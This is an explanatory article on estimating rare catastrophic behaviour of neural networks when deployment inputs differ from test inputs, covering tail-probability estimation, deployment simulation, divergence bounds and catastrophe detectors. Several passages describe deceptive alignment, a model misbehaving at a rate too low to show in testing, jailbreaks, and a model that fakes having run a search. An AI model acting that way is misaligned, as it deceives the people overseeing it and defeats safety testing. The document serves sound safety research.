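# Estimating neural network tail risk when deployment inputs differ from training inputs

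## Why a tail probability depends on the input distribution

A neural network's tail probability is the chance that it does a specified rare thing, usually something very harmful, on an input drawn at random from a stated distribution. In statistics, the tails of a distribution are its thin ends, where the unlikely values lie. Developers train networks to do well on average, but good average performance is weak evidence about the tails, because an assistant can handle a hundred million requests sensibly and give a disastrous answer to the next one. Some AI safety researchers therefore try to measure tail probabilities directly. They call this task low probability estimation when the probability is too small to find by random testing.

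An input distribution assigns a probability to every input a model might receive. The distribution used in testing can differ from the distribution of users' inputs, which nobody knows in advance. This difference is called distribution shift, and it can make a tail probability estimate badly wrong for users' inputs even if the estimate is exactly right for the test inputs.

### The setting

Mark Xu described the problem in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, published in 2024 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works mainly on the theory of AI alignment. His running example is a powerful AI engineering assistant, M, which takes a project description x and suggests an action, M(x). Its owners want help with many kinds of project but want it never to suggest something that leads to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. Xu reserves "catastrophic" for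 behaviour that must not happen even once, such as destroying all life on Earth. The term excludes less severe harms, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

A second function, the catastrophe detector C, outputs 1 when an action counts as catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Add a reference distribution D over project descriptions, and the tail probability is

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D.

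Xu assumes that C has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, that there is some useful assistant that never sets it off, and that the owners cannot feasibly run C on every suggestion during deployment. If they could run it on every suggestion, they could block the bad ones, though blocking might be dangerous in an emergency with no safe action to fall back on.

M is deterministic here, while real language models generate text partly at random. This difference matters little for the definition, because the random bits can be treated as an extra part of the input, as Jacob Hilton of ARC remarks in the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025). It does, however, distinguish Xu's quantity from the one in Angell, Singhal and colleagues' *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which is the chance that a random response to one fixed prompt is harmful.

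### Where random sampling gives out

The obvious method is to draw n inputs from the input distribution D, run the model on each, and divide the number of catastrophes by n. If the true probability is p, the expected number of catastrophes is np, and the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). When p is well below 1/n, the count is almost always zero.

In *Low Probability Estimation*, David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, gives an example in which testers can do only 10,000 runs and see no catastrophe. The true probability of catastrophe could be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. A clean record has about a 90% chance in the first case and is almost certain in the second, so it hardly helps to distinguish them. It does rule out large values, since a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance if the probability were above about 3 in 10,000. But that is weak assurance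 about something that must never happen across billions of requests. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) makes the same point about probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰, which sampling cannot distinguish.

Instead of sampling blindly, testers can use a red team, meaning people or programs that search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Importance sampling can turn such a search into a probability estimate. Testers draw inputs from a distribution that makes the misbehavior common, then weight each hit by the ratio of the input's probability under the original distribution to its probability under the new one. This can greatly reduce the computation needed, but it still requires at least one hit.

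ARC wants to estimate the probability of a rare output without having to find an input that produces it. It argues that this is possible partly from an example in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, its summary of Wu and Hilton's paper. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard function that scrambles any text into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but anyone who treats the hash as random can estimate the probability of that output as 2⁻²⁵⁶. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a more practical example, with a model M, an input distribution D and a detector C that outputs 1 when M's behavior is catastrophic. Suppose an analyst learns from the internals of C that it outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, and learns from M and D that the three are independent. If each holds on one input in a million,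 the catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million.

Wu and Hilton tested several methods for estimating the probabilities of rare outputs from small language models with one to four layers. The true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was allowed about 65,000 runs of the model, while the true values came from about 4.3 billion runs. A method that extrapolated from the model's internal activity did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

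Multiplying the probabilities of separate properties also assumes that they are independent under the input distribution D. Matolcsi imagines an assistant that behaves catastrophically on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind all at once. Each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties were independent, the probability of all three would be (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². But if all three occur together in one prompt in a million, which the samples could easily have missed, the true probability is 125,000 times higher. Even a perfect account of M would not settle which figure is right, because the correlation depends on what people write.

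### One model, two distributions

M and C together determine the set B of catastrophic inputs. The tail probability is the total probability that the input distribution D assigns to B. Changing D therefore changes the tail probability even though B stays the same, whereas retraining the model changes B itself.

Suppose the engineering assistant suggests a catastrophic action in response to one in every thousand descriptions of high-security virus laboratories, and to no other input. Among the general engineering requests that its developers test, one in a million concerns such a laboratory, so the tail probability under D is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³, or one in a billion. Later, a firm that specialises in these laboratories becomes a major customer, and one request in a hundred now concerns such a laboratory. If the mix of laboratory requests is otherwise the same, the tail probability under Q, the distribution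 of inputs in deployment, is 10⁻² × 10⁻³, or one in 100,000. This is ten thousand times higher than under D, although the network's weights have not changed.

Without some restriction on the input distribution, the tail probability can take any value from 0 to 1. It is 1 if the distribution puts all its weight on one member of B, and 0 if it puts none on B. The phrase "the model's tail risk" is therefore incomplete without an input distribution.

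Measurements on real models show the same dependence. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a prompt makes a model generate at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments), which is costly but hardly catastrophic. Their method draws a random vector and converts it into a string of 40 tokens using the internal token representations of a surrogate model, so changing the surrogate changes the distribution of prompts. For most models, they tried two surrogates, the model itself and the small model Qwen3-0.6B.

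| Model under test | Probability, own surrogate | Probability, Qwen3-0.6B surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.545 | 0.0093 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.305 | 0.0182 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.0191 | 0.0904 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 |

Changing the surrogate lowers Nemotron's figure by a factor of almost 60 and raises Mistral's nearly fivefold. Mistral is about ten times worse than Nemotron in the second column, the only one that compares the models on the same prompts. The first column makes Nemotron look far worse than Mistral. Eshra and colleagues reasonably conclude that a new surrogate changes the quantity being measured and that there is no intrinsic failure rate. They add that none of these numbers estimates how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Their prompts are strings of tokens that few users would type, so the experiment gives good evidence that D matters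 but little about any particular Q.

### Volume and shift

Why worry about behaviour so rare that it never appeared in training? Wu and Hilton give two reasons, which call for different remedies.

One difference is that a model may meet far more inputs in deployment than its developers could train or test it on. Suppose the assistant's tail probability is one in a billion, and the deployment inputs come from exactly the distribution that the testers used. Over a billion independent inputs, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 63%. A test on a million inputs would have had about a 0.1% chance of finding one. If the inputs are not independent, for example because many users paste in the same text, the expected number of catastrophes is still one, but they cluster, so the chance of at least one is lower. Xu notes that a model with harmful aims could exploit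 this volume without distinguishing training from deployment, by misbehaving at a constant rate too low to show up in training.

With a sound estimate of the tail probability per input, developers can calculate the risk over a given number of inputs. If they will accept a 1% chance of catastrophe over a billion inputs, they need a tail probability of about 10⁻¹¹ per input, and they can train towards that number.

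A shift in the input distribution changes the probability of catastrophe. After the laboratory firm arrives, a billion requests bring about 10,000 expected catastrophes where the old estimate implied one, and even an exact estimate under D would not have predicted the increase. Hilton calls shift the main reason to care about very small probabilities, and the arithmetic supports this. At 10⁻²⁰ per input, even a trillion inputs from D carry only a one-in-100-million chance of a catastrophe, so volume alone gives little reason for concern. Shift still does, because any probability above zero means that D can produce some inputs in B, and those inputs may be more likely under Q.

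Between them, Xu and Wu and Hilton name four ways for this to happen. Users may find new uses that involve inputs the developers never considered. Adversarial users may search for catastrophic inputs, perhaps with more resources than the red team had; Xu points out that people often jailbreak AI systems (get round their safeguards) shortly after release. A model's goals may also generalise wrongly, matching the intended goals on the training inputs but not on others. Finally, a model may look for clues about whether it is in training and behave well only there, which is known as deceptive alignment.

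New uses, adversaries and deceptive alignment can each make the catastrophic inputs B more likely in deployment, but in different ways. New uses change the input distribution without regard to B, so they may raise or lower the tail probability. An adversary deliberately makes inputs in B more likely. With a deceptively aligned model, B lies among the inputs that occur in deployment but not in testing. A modest allowance for error might cover the shift from new uses, but it would protect poorly against the other two, where the shift and the catastrophe have a common cause.

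Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, argues in *Returning to ARC* that developers cannot yet predict which changes to a large network's inputs would make it stop working, because nobody understands why it works. ARC hopes that a mechanistic explanation of a model's good behaviour would also show on which inputs that behaviour would fail.

### What Xu concedes

In the "Distributional Shift" appendix to his post, Xu writes that estimates on a fixed distribution "might be highly uninformative" about the chance of catastrophe in practice. He offers two rough ideas for choosing a better distribution, which are to add noise to the training inputs or to use the process by which a red team generates its attacks. He grants that neither would expose every deceptively aligned model, since such a model may misbehave only on inputs that the testers cannot construct. For those cases he hopes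 for estimates that use whatever information the model has about its future inputs, but he does not claim to have a method.

Adversarial training has the same problem, according to the appendix. A red team finds inputs that cause catastrophic behavior, and the developers train the model until those inputs no longer do. The red team also wants inputs that will come up in practice, but the ones it finds may look nothing like those. Hilton gave much the same answer when a listener asked why the probability on an ordinary distribution should represent the probability on an adversarial one, though he said he wasn't sure it was a very good answer.

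The comparison with adversarial training is a fair reply to people who prefer that method, but it doesn't show whether a system is safe, because adversarial training handles changed inputs poorly. Wu and Hilton report that robustness against one method of search generally transfers weakly to another. Estimation does have an easier target. A red team has to produce an actual catastrophic input, while an estimator of the kind ARC wants needs only a distribution that gives such inputs some weight.

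Distributional shift has motivated funding for this work. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for proposals in technical AI safety from the foundation now named Coefficient Giving, included an entry on "white-box estimation of rare misbehavior", where "white-box" means that the researcher can look inside the model. The foundation was worried that AI systems may behave egregiously only in scenarios that are hard to find in testing but that distributional shift could bring about naturally in deployment. It preferred test settings in which brute-force sampling could check the estimates. This is sensible for comparing methods, but it only checks whether an estimate is right on D, not whether D resembles the inputs the model will receive in deployment.

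*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by an ARC researcher, says that the distribution that matters most looks like "plausible inputs for GPT-6", and that ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about how to handle it. Some facts about this distribution have to be measured, because no analysis of a network's weights will reveal how often people ask for homework help and how often for relationship advice.

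## Estimating from expected use, and bounding the error when use changes

The most natural reference distribution for an assistant is a sample of the requests people already send it. A company with a product on the market has millions of these and can count how many concern homework, for example. But a very rare harm may not appear in the sample, and users of the next model may ask for different things.

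### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tried this approach with ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations and cut off each conversation after the chosen message. The unreleased model writes the next reply. A second language model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing tool results or helping with violent crime. The forecast for each kind is the share of replies that show it. After release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real traffic and compares the results with the forecasts.

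Here the reference distribution D consists of conversations with the old model, and the deployment distribution Q consists of conversations with the new one. D and Q would differ even if users never changed their habits, because the earlier turns of each replayed conversation contain the old model's replies.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. The forecasts for two earlier models were retrospective. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, the forecast and actual rates correlated strongly on a logarithmic scale (r = 0.91), and the median error was a factor of 1.5. When the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation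 predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older test, which used prompts that had caused trouble before, was correct in 7 of 13.

The much simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall as simulation, which scored better in only 11 of the 20 categories. TheTEAM's worst miss was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

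Williams and colleagues measured how much of this error came from a change in what users asked by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2's period and on conversations from its own. Since only the conversations differed, any gap between the two rates came from the shift in inputs. The largest gap was a factor of about 2.5. Most of the big errors, including calculator hacking, came from differences between the replay software and the live service. Even quite old conversations were useful. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent data.

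This is good evidence that gradual changes in a chat product have little effect on the rates of fairly common misbehaviour. The rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to 320 per 100,000 replies. A category like "fabricated facts" probably draws on many kinds of conversation, so a surge in one kind changes the total only slightly. But a one-in-a-billion catastrophe may depend on a single narrow kind of request, as with the virus laboratories in the earlier example. The sample also left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex, access through the programming interface and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do.

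The method has too little data to measure very rare events. OpenAI does not expect it to work for behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour had a higher threshold, about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, the 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 would contain about 20 instances, and the team assumed that its audit would reliably notice a new kind only if there were at least ten. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the bias, but they acknowledge that this would not reveal failures that arise only from a new ability and that old conversations do not trigger.

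### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

One way past this limit is to get more information from each prompt by estimating its chance of producing a harmful reply. That chance may be, say, one in a million even if every reply so far has been harmless. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the prompt's elicitation probability, p(x), and forecast its highest value among the prompts in a deployment much bigger than the test.

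They first measure p(x) for each test prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p(x)), which rises as p(x) rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that among the highest scores the fraction of prompts scoring above ψ follows

ln(fraction above ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they set the fraction to 1/n and solve for ψ.

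Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves the exponent, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of about 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹. A test of 1,000 prompts might produce no harmful replies, even though the forecast for a deployment of 100,000 is that at least one prompt will produce a harmful reply about a tenth of the time.

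The main experiment concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with prompts written by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had been tuned only to be helpful. The team used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, up to three orders of magnitude more than were tested. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

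These experiments deal only with volume. Jones and colleagues assume that the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they say they did not study shifts between the two. The method looks especially exposed to such shifts, since ten prompts determine the whole line and a new group of users could easily supply ten worse ones. For deployment, they suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities on live traffic and refitting the line as use changes. That would help with gradual change, but not with a catastrophe in the first week.

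### Separating what people ask from how the model responds

The elicitation probability also makes it possible to write the tail probability under Q as

P_Q = Σ Q(x) p(x), summed over all prompts x.

The model determines p(x), and its users determine Q(x). If only the users change, p(x) stays the same, so developers who have already measured it can calculate the new tail probability without running the model again.

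Recent methods can estimate p(x) from far fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues suppress internal activity associated with refusal to create an unsafe version of the model. They then use importance sampling, drawing replies from the unsafe version with the prompt held fixed. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 replies. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's weights instead. They have estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, though only on small models and for events whose true probability they could check. They note that deployment risk may average over many inputs, but they too hold the input fixed.

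To combine such estimates, draw n prompts from D and weight each by its density ratio, Q(x)/D(x):

P_Q ≈ (1/n) Σ [Q(xᵢ)/D(xᵢ)] p(xᵢ).

For example, suppose testers measured p(x) on 10,000 prompts. The 9,900 coding prompts have an average p(x) of 10⁻¹⁰, and the 100 chemistry prompts have an average of 10⁻⁶. The tail probability under D is about 10⁻⁸, nearly all of it from chemistry. If chemistry then grows from 1% of use to 20%, each chemistry prompt gets a weight of 20 and each coding prompt a weight of about 0.8, and the tail probability rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

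The calculation depends on which 100 chemistry prompts were sampled. An average of 10⁻⁶ could come from one prompt at 10⁻⁴ and 99 near zero, and another sample of 100 might easily include no prompt like that one. Angell and colleagues found similar unevenness when they had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. The chance of a harmful answer often varied by several orders of magnitude across rewordings of the same request. For the model Phi-4, a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes ranged from about one in a million to 19%. Estimates from 30% of the rewordings did predict the worst cases among the other 70%, but both groups came from the same distribution.

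Reweighting also cannot estimate the risk from kinds of prompts that nobody sampled. If the new users ask biology questions and the 10,000 prompts contain none, there is no p(x) for them to give more weight to.

### How far a shift can raise a one-in-a-billion risk

Before deployment, developers rarely know Q well enough to calculate the weights. They might assume only that Q is close to D and ask how high the tail probability could be. This is the central question in distributionally robust optimisation, where a decision is evaluated under the worst distribution within some distance of a reference distribution. The answer depends heavily on the distance measure. For example, a model's catastrophic inputs, the set B, might have probability p = 10⁻⁹ under D.

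The most protective assumption is a limit on the density ratio for every single input. If no input is more than 1,000 times likelier under Q than under D, then the inputs in B together are at most 1,000 times likelier, and the tail probability is at most 10⁻⁶. (The reciprocal of the largest density ratio is the coverage of Q by D.)

Other measures average over inputs. The chi-square divergence is the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1, for inputs drawn from D:

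χ² = Σ D(x) [Q(x)/D(x) − 1]².

A reweighted sample of n prompts is roughly as informative as n/(1 + χ²) prompts drawn directly from Q. In the chemistry example, χ² is about 3.6, so the 10,000 prompts are as informative as about 2,150 drawn from Q.

Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, show how to find the worst case. Suppose Q makes some members of B much likelier and others only a little. Replacing their density ratios with the average ratio over B leaves the probability of B unchanged and never increases the divergence. The same is true of the inputs outside B. It is therefore enough to consider distributions that scale all of B by one factor and everything else by another, and only two numbers matter, the old probability p and the new probability q. For the chi-square divergence the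 largest possible q is

p + √(χ² p(1 − p)).

With χ² = 1 and p = 10⁻⁹, this is about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, for inputs drawn from Q. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Reduced to the same two numbers, it becomes

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

Setting this equal to 1 nat and solving numerically gives q ≈ 0.06, so about 6% of deployment inputs could be catastrophic. Even 0.1 nat allows about 0.7%.

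| Limit on the shift from D to Q | Highest tail probability, starting from 10⁻⁹ | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| No input more than 1,000 times likelier | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000-fold |
| Chi-square divergence of 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 32,000-fold |
| KL divergence of 0.1 nat | 0.7% | about 7 million-fold |
| KL divergence of 1 nat | 6% | about 59 million-fold |

Two distributions only 0.1 nat apart can differ this much because the distance between them is an average over all inputs, and a large change in the probability of a small share of inputs adds little to that average. In the worst case, Q draws 99.3% of its inputs from D and the other 0.7% from B. Inputs in B become almost 7 million times more likely, but the logarithm of 7 million is only about 16, and 0.7% of 16 is about 0.1.

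Reducing the tail probability under D helps little if the KL divergence is the only limit on how far deployment inputs can differ from D. A model a thousand times safer, with p = 10⁻¹², could still reach a tail probability of 4.3% at a divergence of 1 nat. Divergences that penalize large density ratios more heavily give tighter bounds. Aigner-Horev and colleagues study the Cressie–Read family of divergences, which average the k-th power of the density ratio. For small p, the worst case grows in proportion to p^(1 − 1/k). This is the square root of p when k = 2, the chi-square case, and gets closer to p itself as k increases. The KL divergence is the limit as k falls to 1, where the exponent falls to zero. If the quantity being estimated is an unbounded loss, the worst case can be infinite. According to *What's in a ball?* (2015), even a small KL distance from some distributions allows others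 with tails so heavy that they have no finite expected value.

All these figures assume that the shift moves probability exactly onto B, which ordinary changes in use seldom do. In the earlier example, the arrival of the laboratory firm raised the tail probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. The KL divergence of that shift is only about 0.08 nats. The worst-case tail probability at that divergence is about 0.6%, nearly 600 times the true figure, so the KL bound is far too high for this shift. Yet a reader who saw only the small divergence could wrongly conclude that the risk had barely changed, when it had risen by a factor of 10,000.

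Developers also could not easily show that a divergence is small enough. To guarantee that a probability of 10⁻⁹ rises no more than tenfold, they would need a KL divergence below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ nats, and no realistic sample of prompts could establish that. Two samples of long prompts share almost no exact text, so in practice developers have to compare broad topics. Grouping prompts by topic hides any change within a topic, so it can only lower the measured divergence.

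If Q contains inputs that D excludes, the density ratio has a zero in the denominator and no bound of this kind exists. Aigner-Horev and colleagues exclude this case by considering only distributions under which anything impossible under D remains impossible. If one deployment request in 1,000 is of a kind that D could never produce, and nothing more is known about such requests, they alone could contribute up to one in 1,000 to the tail probability.

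### Operational profiles

Engineers who test safety software have a more usable version of the density-ratio bound. They describe expected use with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of demand a system will face and the probability of each. For software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, each type of incident is one kind of demand. Before the Sizewell B power station in Britain opened, testers put its protection system through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure probability of one in 1,000. The international standard IEC 61508 recommends such tests, but on the assumption that the test demands have the same distribution as the real ones.

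*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) covers the case where the mix of demands in testing differs from the mix in real use. When the two match, N tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/N on the failure probability, at 95% confidence. When they differ, Bishop and Povyakalo multiply this bound by the largest ratio between a class's share of real demands and its share of the tests. The multiplier is a density ratio, taken over classes instead of single inputs. It is cautious because it allows for all the undetected failures being in the class most underrepresented in the tests.

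In Bishop and Povyakalo's worked example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes, which gives a bound of about 0.1%. One class received only six tests. If that class makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, the multiplier is 51 and the bound rises to 5.1%. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, still 40 times the original figure. An older formula, which they criticise, gives only 0.2% for the same case.

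The remedy requires fairly few extra tests. Adding 300 tests of the neglected class increases the total by a tenth, and the bound then rises only 2.3-fold if any one class gains ten percentage points. With 300 extra tests of every class, the same shift does not raise the bound at all. Testers of language models could likewise run more tests on topics that are rare now but might become common.

Supporting a bound of 10⁻⁹ would still take about three billion tests without a failure, even before adding any extra tests. The bound would also depend on the mix of requests within each topic staying the same, which is doubtful when rewording alone can change the chance of harm so much. If a class has no tests, the multiplier is infinite. Reactor engineers can work from a list of postulated incidents, but nobody has a complete list of what people might ask a general-purpose assistant to do.

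## Widening the distribution to cover unforeseen inputs

If the reference distribution D leaves out some kind of input, an estimate made on D does not cover that input, and the divergence bounds do not apply either. As a test for deceptive alignment, Wu and Hilton propose that developers craft a D "wide enough" to give some probability, even if very small, to every input the model might meet in deployment, then estimate how often the model behaves catastrophically on inputs drawn from D. Developers could do this without knowing the deployment distribution Q in detail, but they would need to know how little probability D gives to the inputs that matter.

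### The coverage inequality

The coverage of Q by D, written e, is the largest fraction for which D(x) is at least e times Q(x) on every input x. It follows that Q(x) is at most D(x)/e. Adding this up over B, the set of inputs on which the model behaves catastrophically, gives

P_Q(B) = Σ Q(x) ≤ Σ D(x)/e = P_D(B)/e.

If e is 10⁻³, developers who want a deployment risk below 10⁻⁹ per input need the estimated risk on D to be below 10⁻¹². This uses the same density-ratio bound as before, but developers now choose D to make the ratio small instead of hoping that users' inputs stay close to an existing D.

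Because of this inequality, a low enough estimate on D limits the deployment risk. But a high estimate doesn't necessarily mean that deployment is dangerous, because the catastrophic inputs may be ones that no user would ever type.

D can be broadened in some ways with only a modest loss of coverage. Suppose the developers can imagine 1,000 very different ways people might use the product and write down an input distribution for each. If each draw from D comes from one of the 1,000 chosen at random, coverage is at least 10⁻³ if any one of them, or any mixture of them, turns out to be right. With a million candidates, the bound would fall to 10⁻⁶.

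Inputs that fit none of the candidates loosen the bound the most. If the coverage condition fails on a share δ of deployment inputs, the bound becomes P_D(B)/e + δ. For a target of 10⁻⁹, δ itself must be below 10⁻⁹, so a distribution that covers 99.9% of deployment inputs falls far short.

### Adding noise

One of Xu's two suggestions for widening the distribution is to add noise to the training inputs. With enough noise, the distribution becomes uniform. Every possible input is then equally likely, so the distribution must include any catastrophic inputs.

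A uniform distribution over prompts includes unforeseen inputs but gives each one almost no probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, so each has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. Suppose a single catastrophic prompt makes up one in a thousand deployment requests. Coverage is then at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰/10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴⁶⁷, and to get the deployment risk below 10⁻⁹ the developers would need an estimate below 10⁻⁴⁷⁶. That is a millionth of the probability of a single prompt, so they would in effect have to prove that no catastrophic prompt exists.

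Milder noise helps only close to the training data. Suppose D takes a training prompt of 100 tokens and replaces each token, with probability 5%, by a random one. The chance of turning that prompt into one particular prompt that differs in five places is about 8 × 10⁻³³, and no other noise rate would make it higher. Even if thousands of variants of the target prompt were equally catastrophic, their combined probability would still be tiny.

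Xu acknowledges that the catastrophic inputs found using noise might be highly unrealistic, and might be only a small fraction of those the model is likely to meet in practice. Xu adds that reducing the probability of catastrophe on random inputs might still reduce it in practice. This is possible, but the coverage inequality doesn't support it when e is around 10⁻⁴⁶⁷.

### Treating a red team as a distribution

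Xu's other suggestion starts from the methods red teams use to make realistic attacks, such as having another AI system modify training inputs or write new ones. Any such method turns random numbers into prompts, so it defines a distribution over prompts. The tail probability on that distribution is the chance that one attack succeeds. Even if all of a red team's million attempts have failed, that probability may be 10⁻¹² rather than zero.

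An estimator could still calculate this probability by multiplying the rates of separate conditions, as in ARC's three-condition example. In Xu's version, a catastrophe requires 20 independent features inside the model to be active at once. If each is active on one attack in a hundred, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Each feature would be active on about 100 of every 10,000 attacks, so a sample of that size would be enough to measure each rate to within about 10%.

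The independence assumption is especially doubtful for a red team's attacks, which may be designed to push in several directions together. The 10,000 attacks would reveal two features that always appear together, but not a correlation that arises only when ten features are already active.

A language model trained on real requests could also serve as D. *A Mike's-Eye View* defends learning the input distribution from samples, even though it does not trust samples of the model's behaviour. Its reason is that training has optimised the model to look good and quite possibly to fool people, while nothing has optimised the source of the data in this way. This is reasonable for ordinary users but not for jailbreak writers, who choose their inputs to get past the developers' defences.

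Language models normally give every string of tokens some probability, and they give sensible prompts far more than the uniform distribution does. But small errors multiply over a long prompt. If the generator gives each successive token 90% of its true probability, its coverage of a 100-token prompt (the generator's probability for the prompt divided by the true probability) is about 3 × 10⁻⁵. At 50% per token, coverage is about 10⁻³⁰. To keep coverage at 10⁻³ or more on every 100-token prompt, the generator must average about 93% per token even on the prompt where it does worst, which is likely to be of a kind missing from its training data.

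### False alarms

A wide distribution D also requires the catastrophe detector C to have a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose a model is perfectly safe, but C wrongly flags its action on one in a million inputs drawn from D. The estimated tail probability is then 10⁻⁶, and with a coverage of 10⁻³ the developers can conclude only that the deployment risk is below 10⁻³. To support a bound of 10⁻⁹ at the same coverage, C would have to raise fewer than one false alarm per trillion inputs.

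Missed catastrophes are less of a problem, provided that C has some chance of detecting each kind. If C detects one in ten, the estimate is ten times too low, and the developers can compensate by making their target for estimated risk ten times lower. This correction is impossible if the model can take a catastrophic action that C can never detect.

Xu's default plan is to build C from a weaker, trusted AI system, which could take longer over each action than the original model did and question that model about it. C could also flag any action it did not understand. But strange inputs tend to produce strange outputs, so on a wide distribution this rule would flag many harmless actions. Xu also points out that image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that cause arbitrary mistakes, and that some harmless actions might fool C in the same way.

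Even a detector that judged every output correctly could flag a harmless assistant. A sufficiently wide D includes prompts that contain a complete plan for a doomsday weapon and ask the assistant to correct the spelling. A harmless assistant might comply and so output the plan. Wu and Hilton therefore say that the definition of catastrophe would have to be so demanding that a model could not meet it "by accident". Showing C the prompt as well as the output, which Xu allows for, would help it identify such cases.

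For Xu's purpose, the false-alarm rate matters mainly relative to the rate at which a deceptive model reveals itself. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign model should almost never take one by accident, while a deceptive model will sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity. If the deceptive model makes that mistake on one test input in 10¹³ and false alarms occur on one in 10¹⁰, the two models will look the same.

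### How the choice of D changes the measurements

In Wu and Hilton's experiment, the input distribution strongly affected how well each estimation method worked. They used eight distributions, each drawing every token independently. One consists of English words at their usual frequencies but in random order, and others use Spanish text, hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code. The rare behaviour occurred when the model's top prediction for the next token was a particular target token. They tested up to 256 target tokens for each distribution.

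The table gives the error for the four-layer model on five of the distributions. The error depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, and a perfect estimate scores zero. The constant is the best single guess for all the tokens, which does about as well as plain sampling can. The gradient and random-walk methods are both forms of importance sampling. The gradient method makes helpful tokens more likely at each position separately. The random-walk method changes one token at a time but scores the whole prompt, so it can find helpful combinations. The extrapolation method splits the model's internal activity into two parts and treats them as independent.

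| Distribution | Constant | Extrapolation | Gradient | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-list prompt ("A for …, R for …") | 2.50 | 2.39 | 2.30 | 0.55 |
| English words | 2.70 | 1.57 | 0.99 | 1.31 |
| Spanish text | 2.64 | 1.77 | 1.66 | 2.19 |
| Capitalised code words | 2.49 | 2.45 | 2.09 | 2.30 |
| Hexadecimal | 2.48 | 2.43 | 2.31 | 2.08 |

The random walk's error is almost four-fifths lower than the constant's on the word-list prompt, but less than a tenth lower on capitalised code words. It easily beats extrapolation on the word lists but does worse than extrapolation on Spanish text. A method that works well on one distribution may therefore fail on another, and a wide D would mix many kinds of input. None of the eight distributions resembles a conversation, and Wu and Hilton suggest using a generative model to define more realistic inputs.

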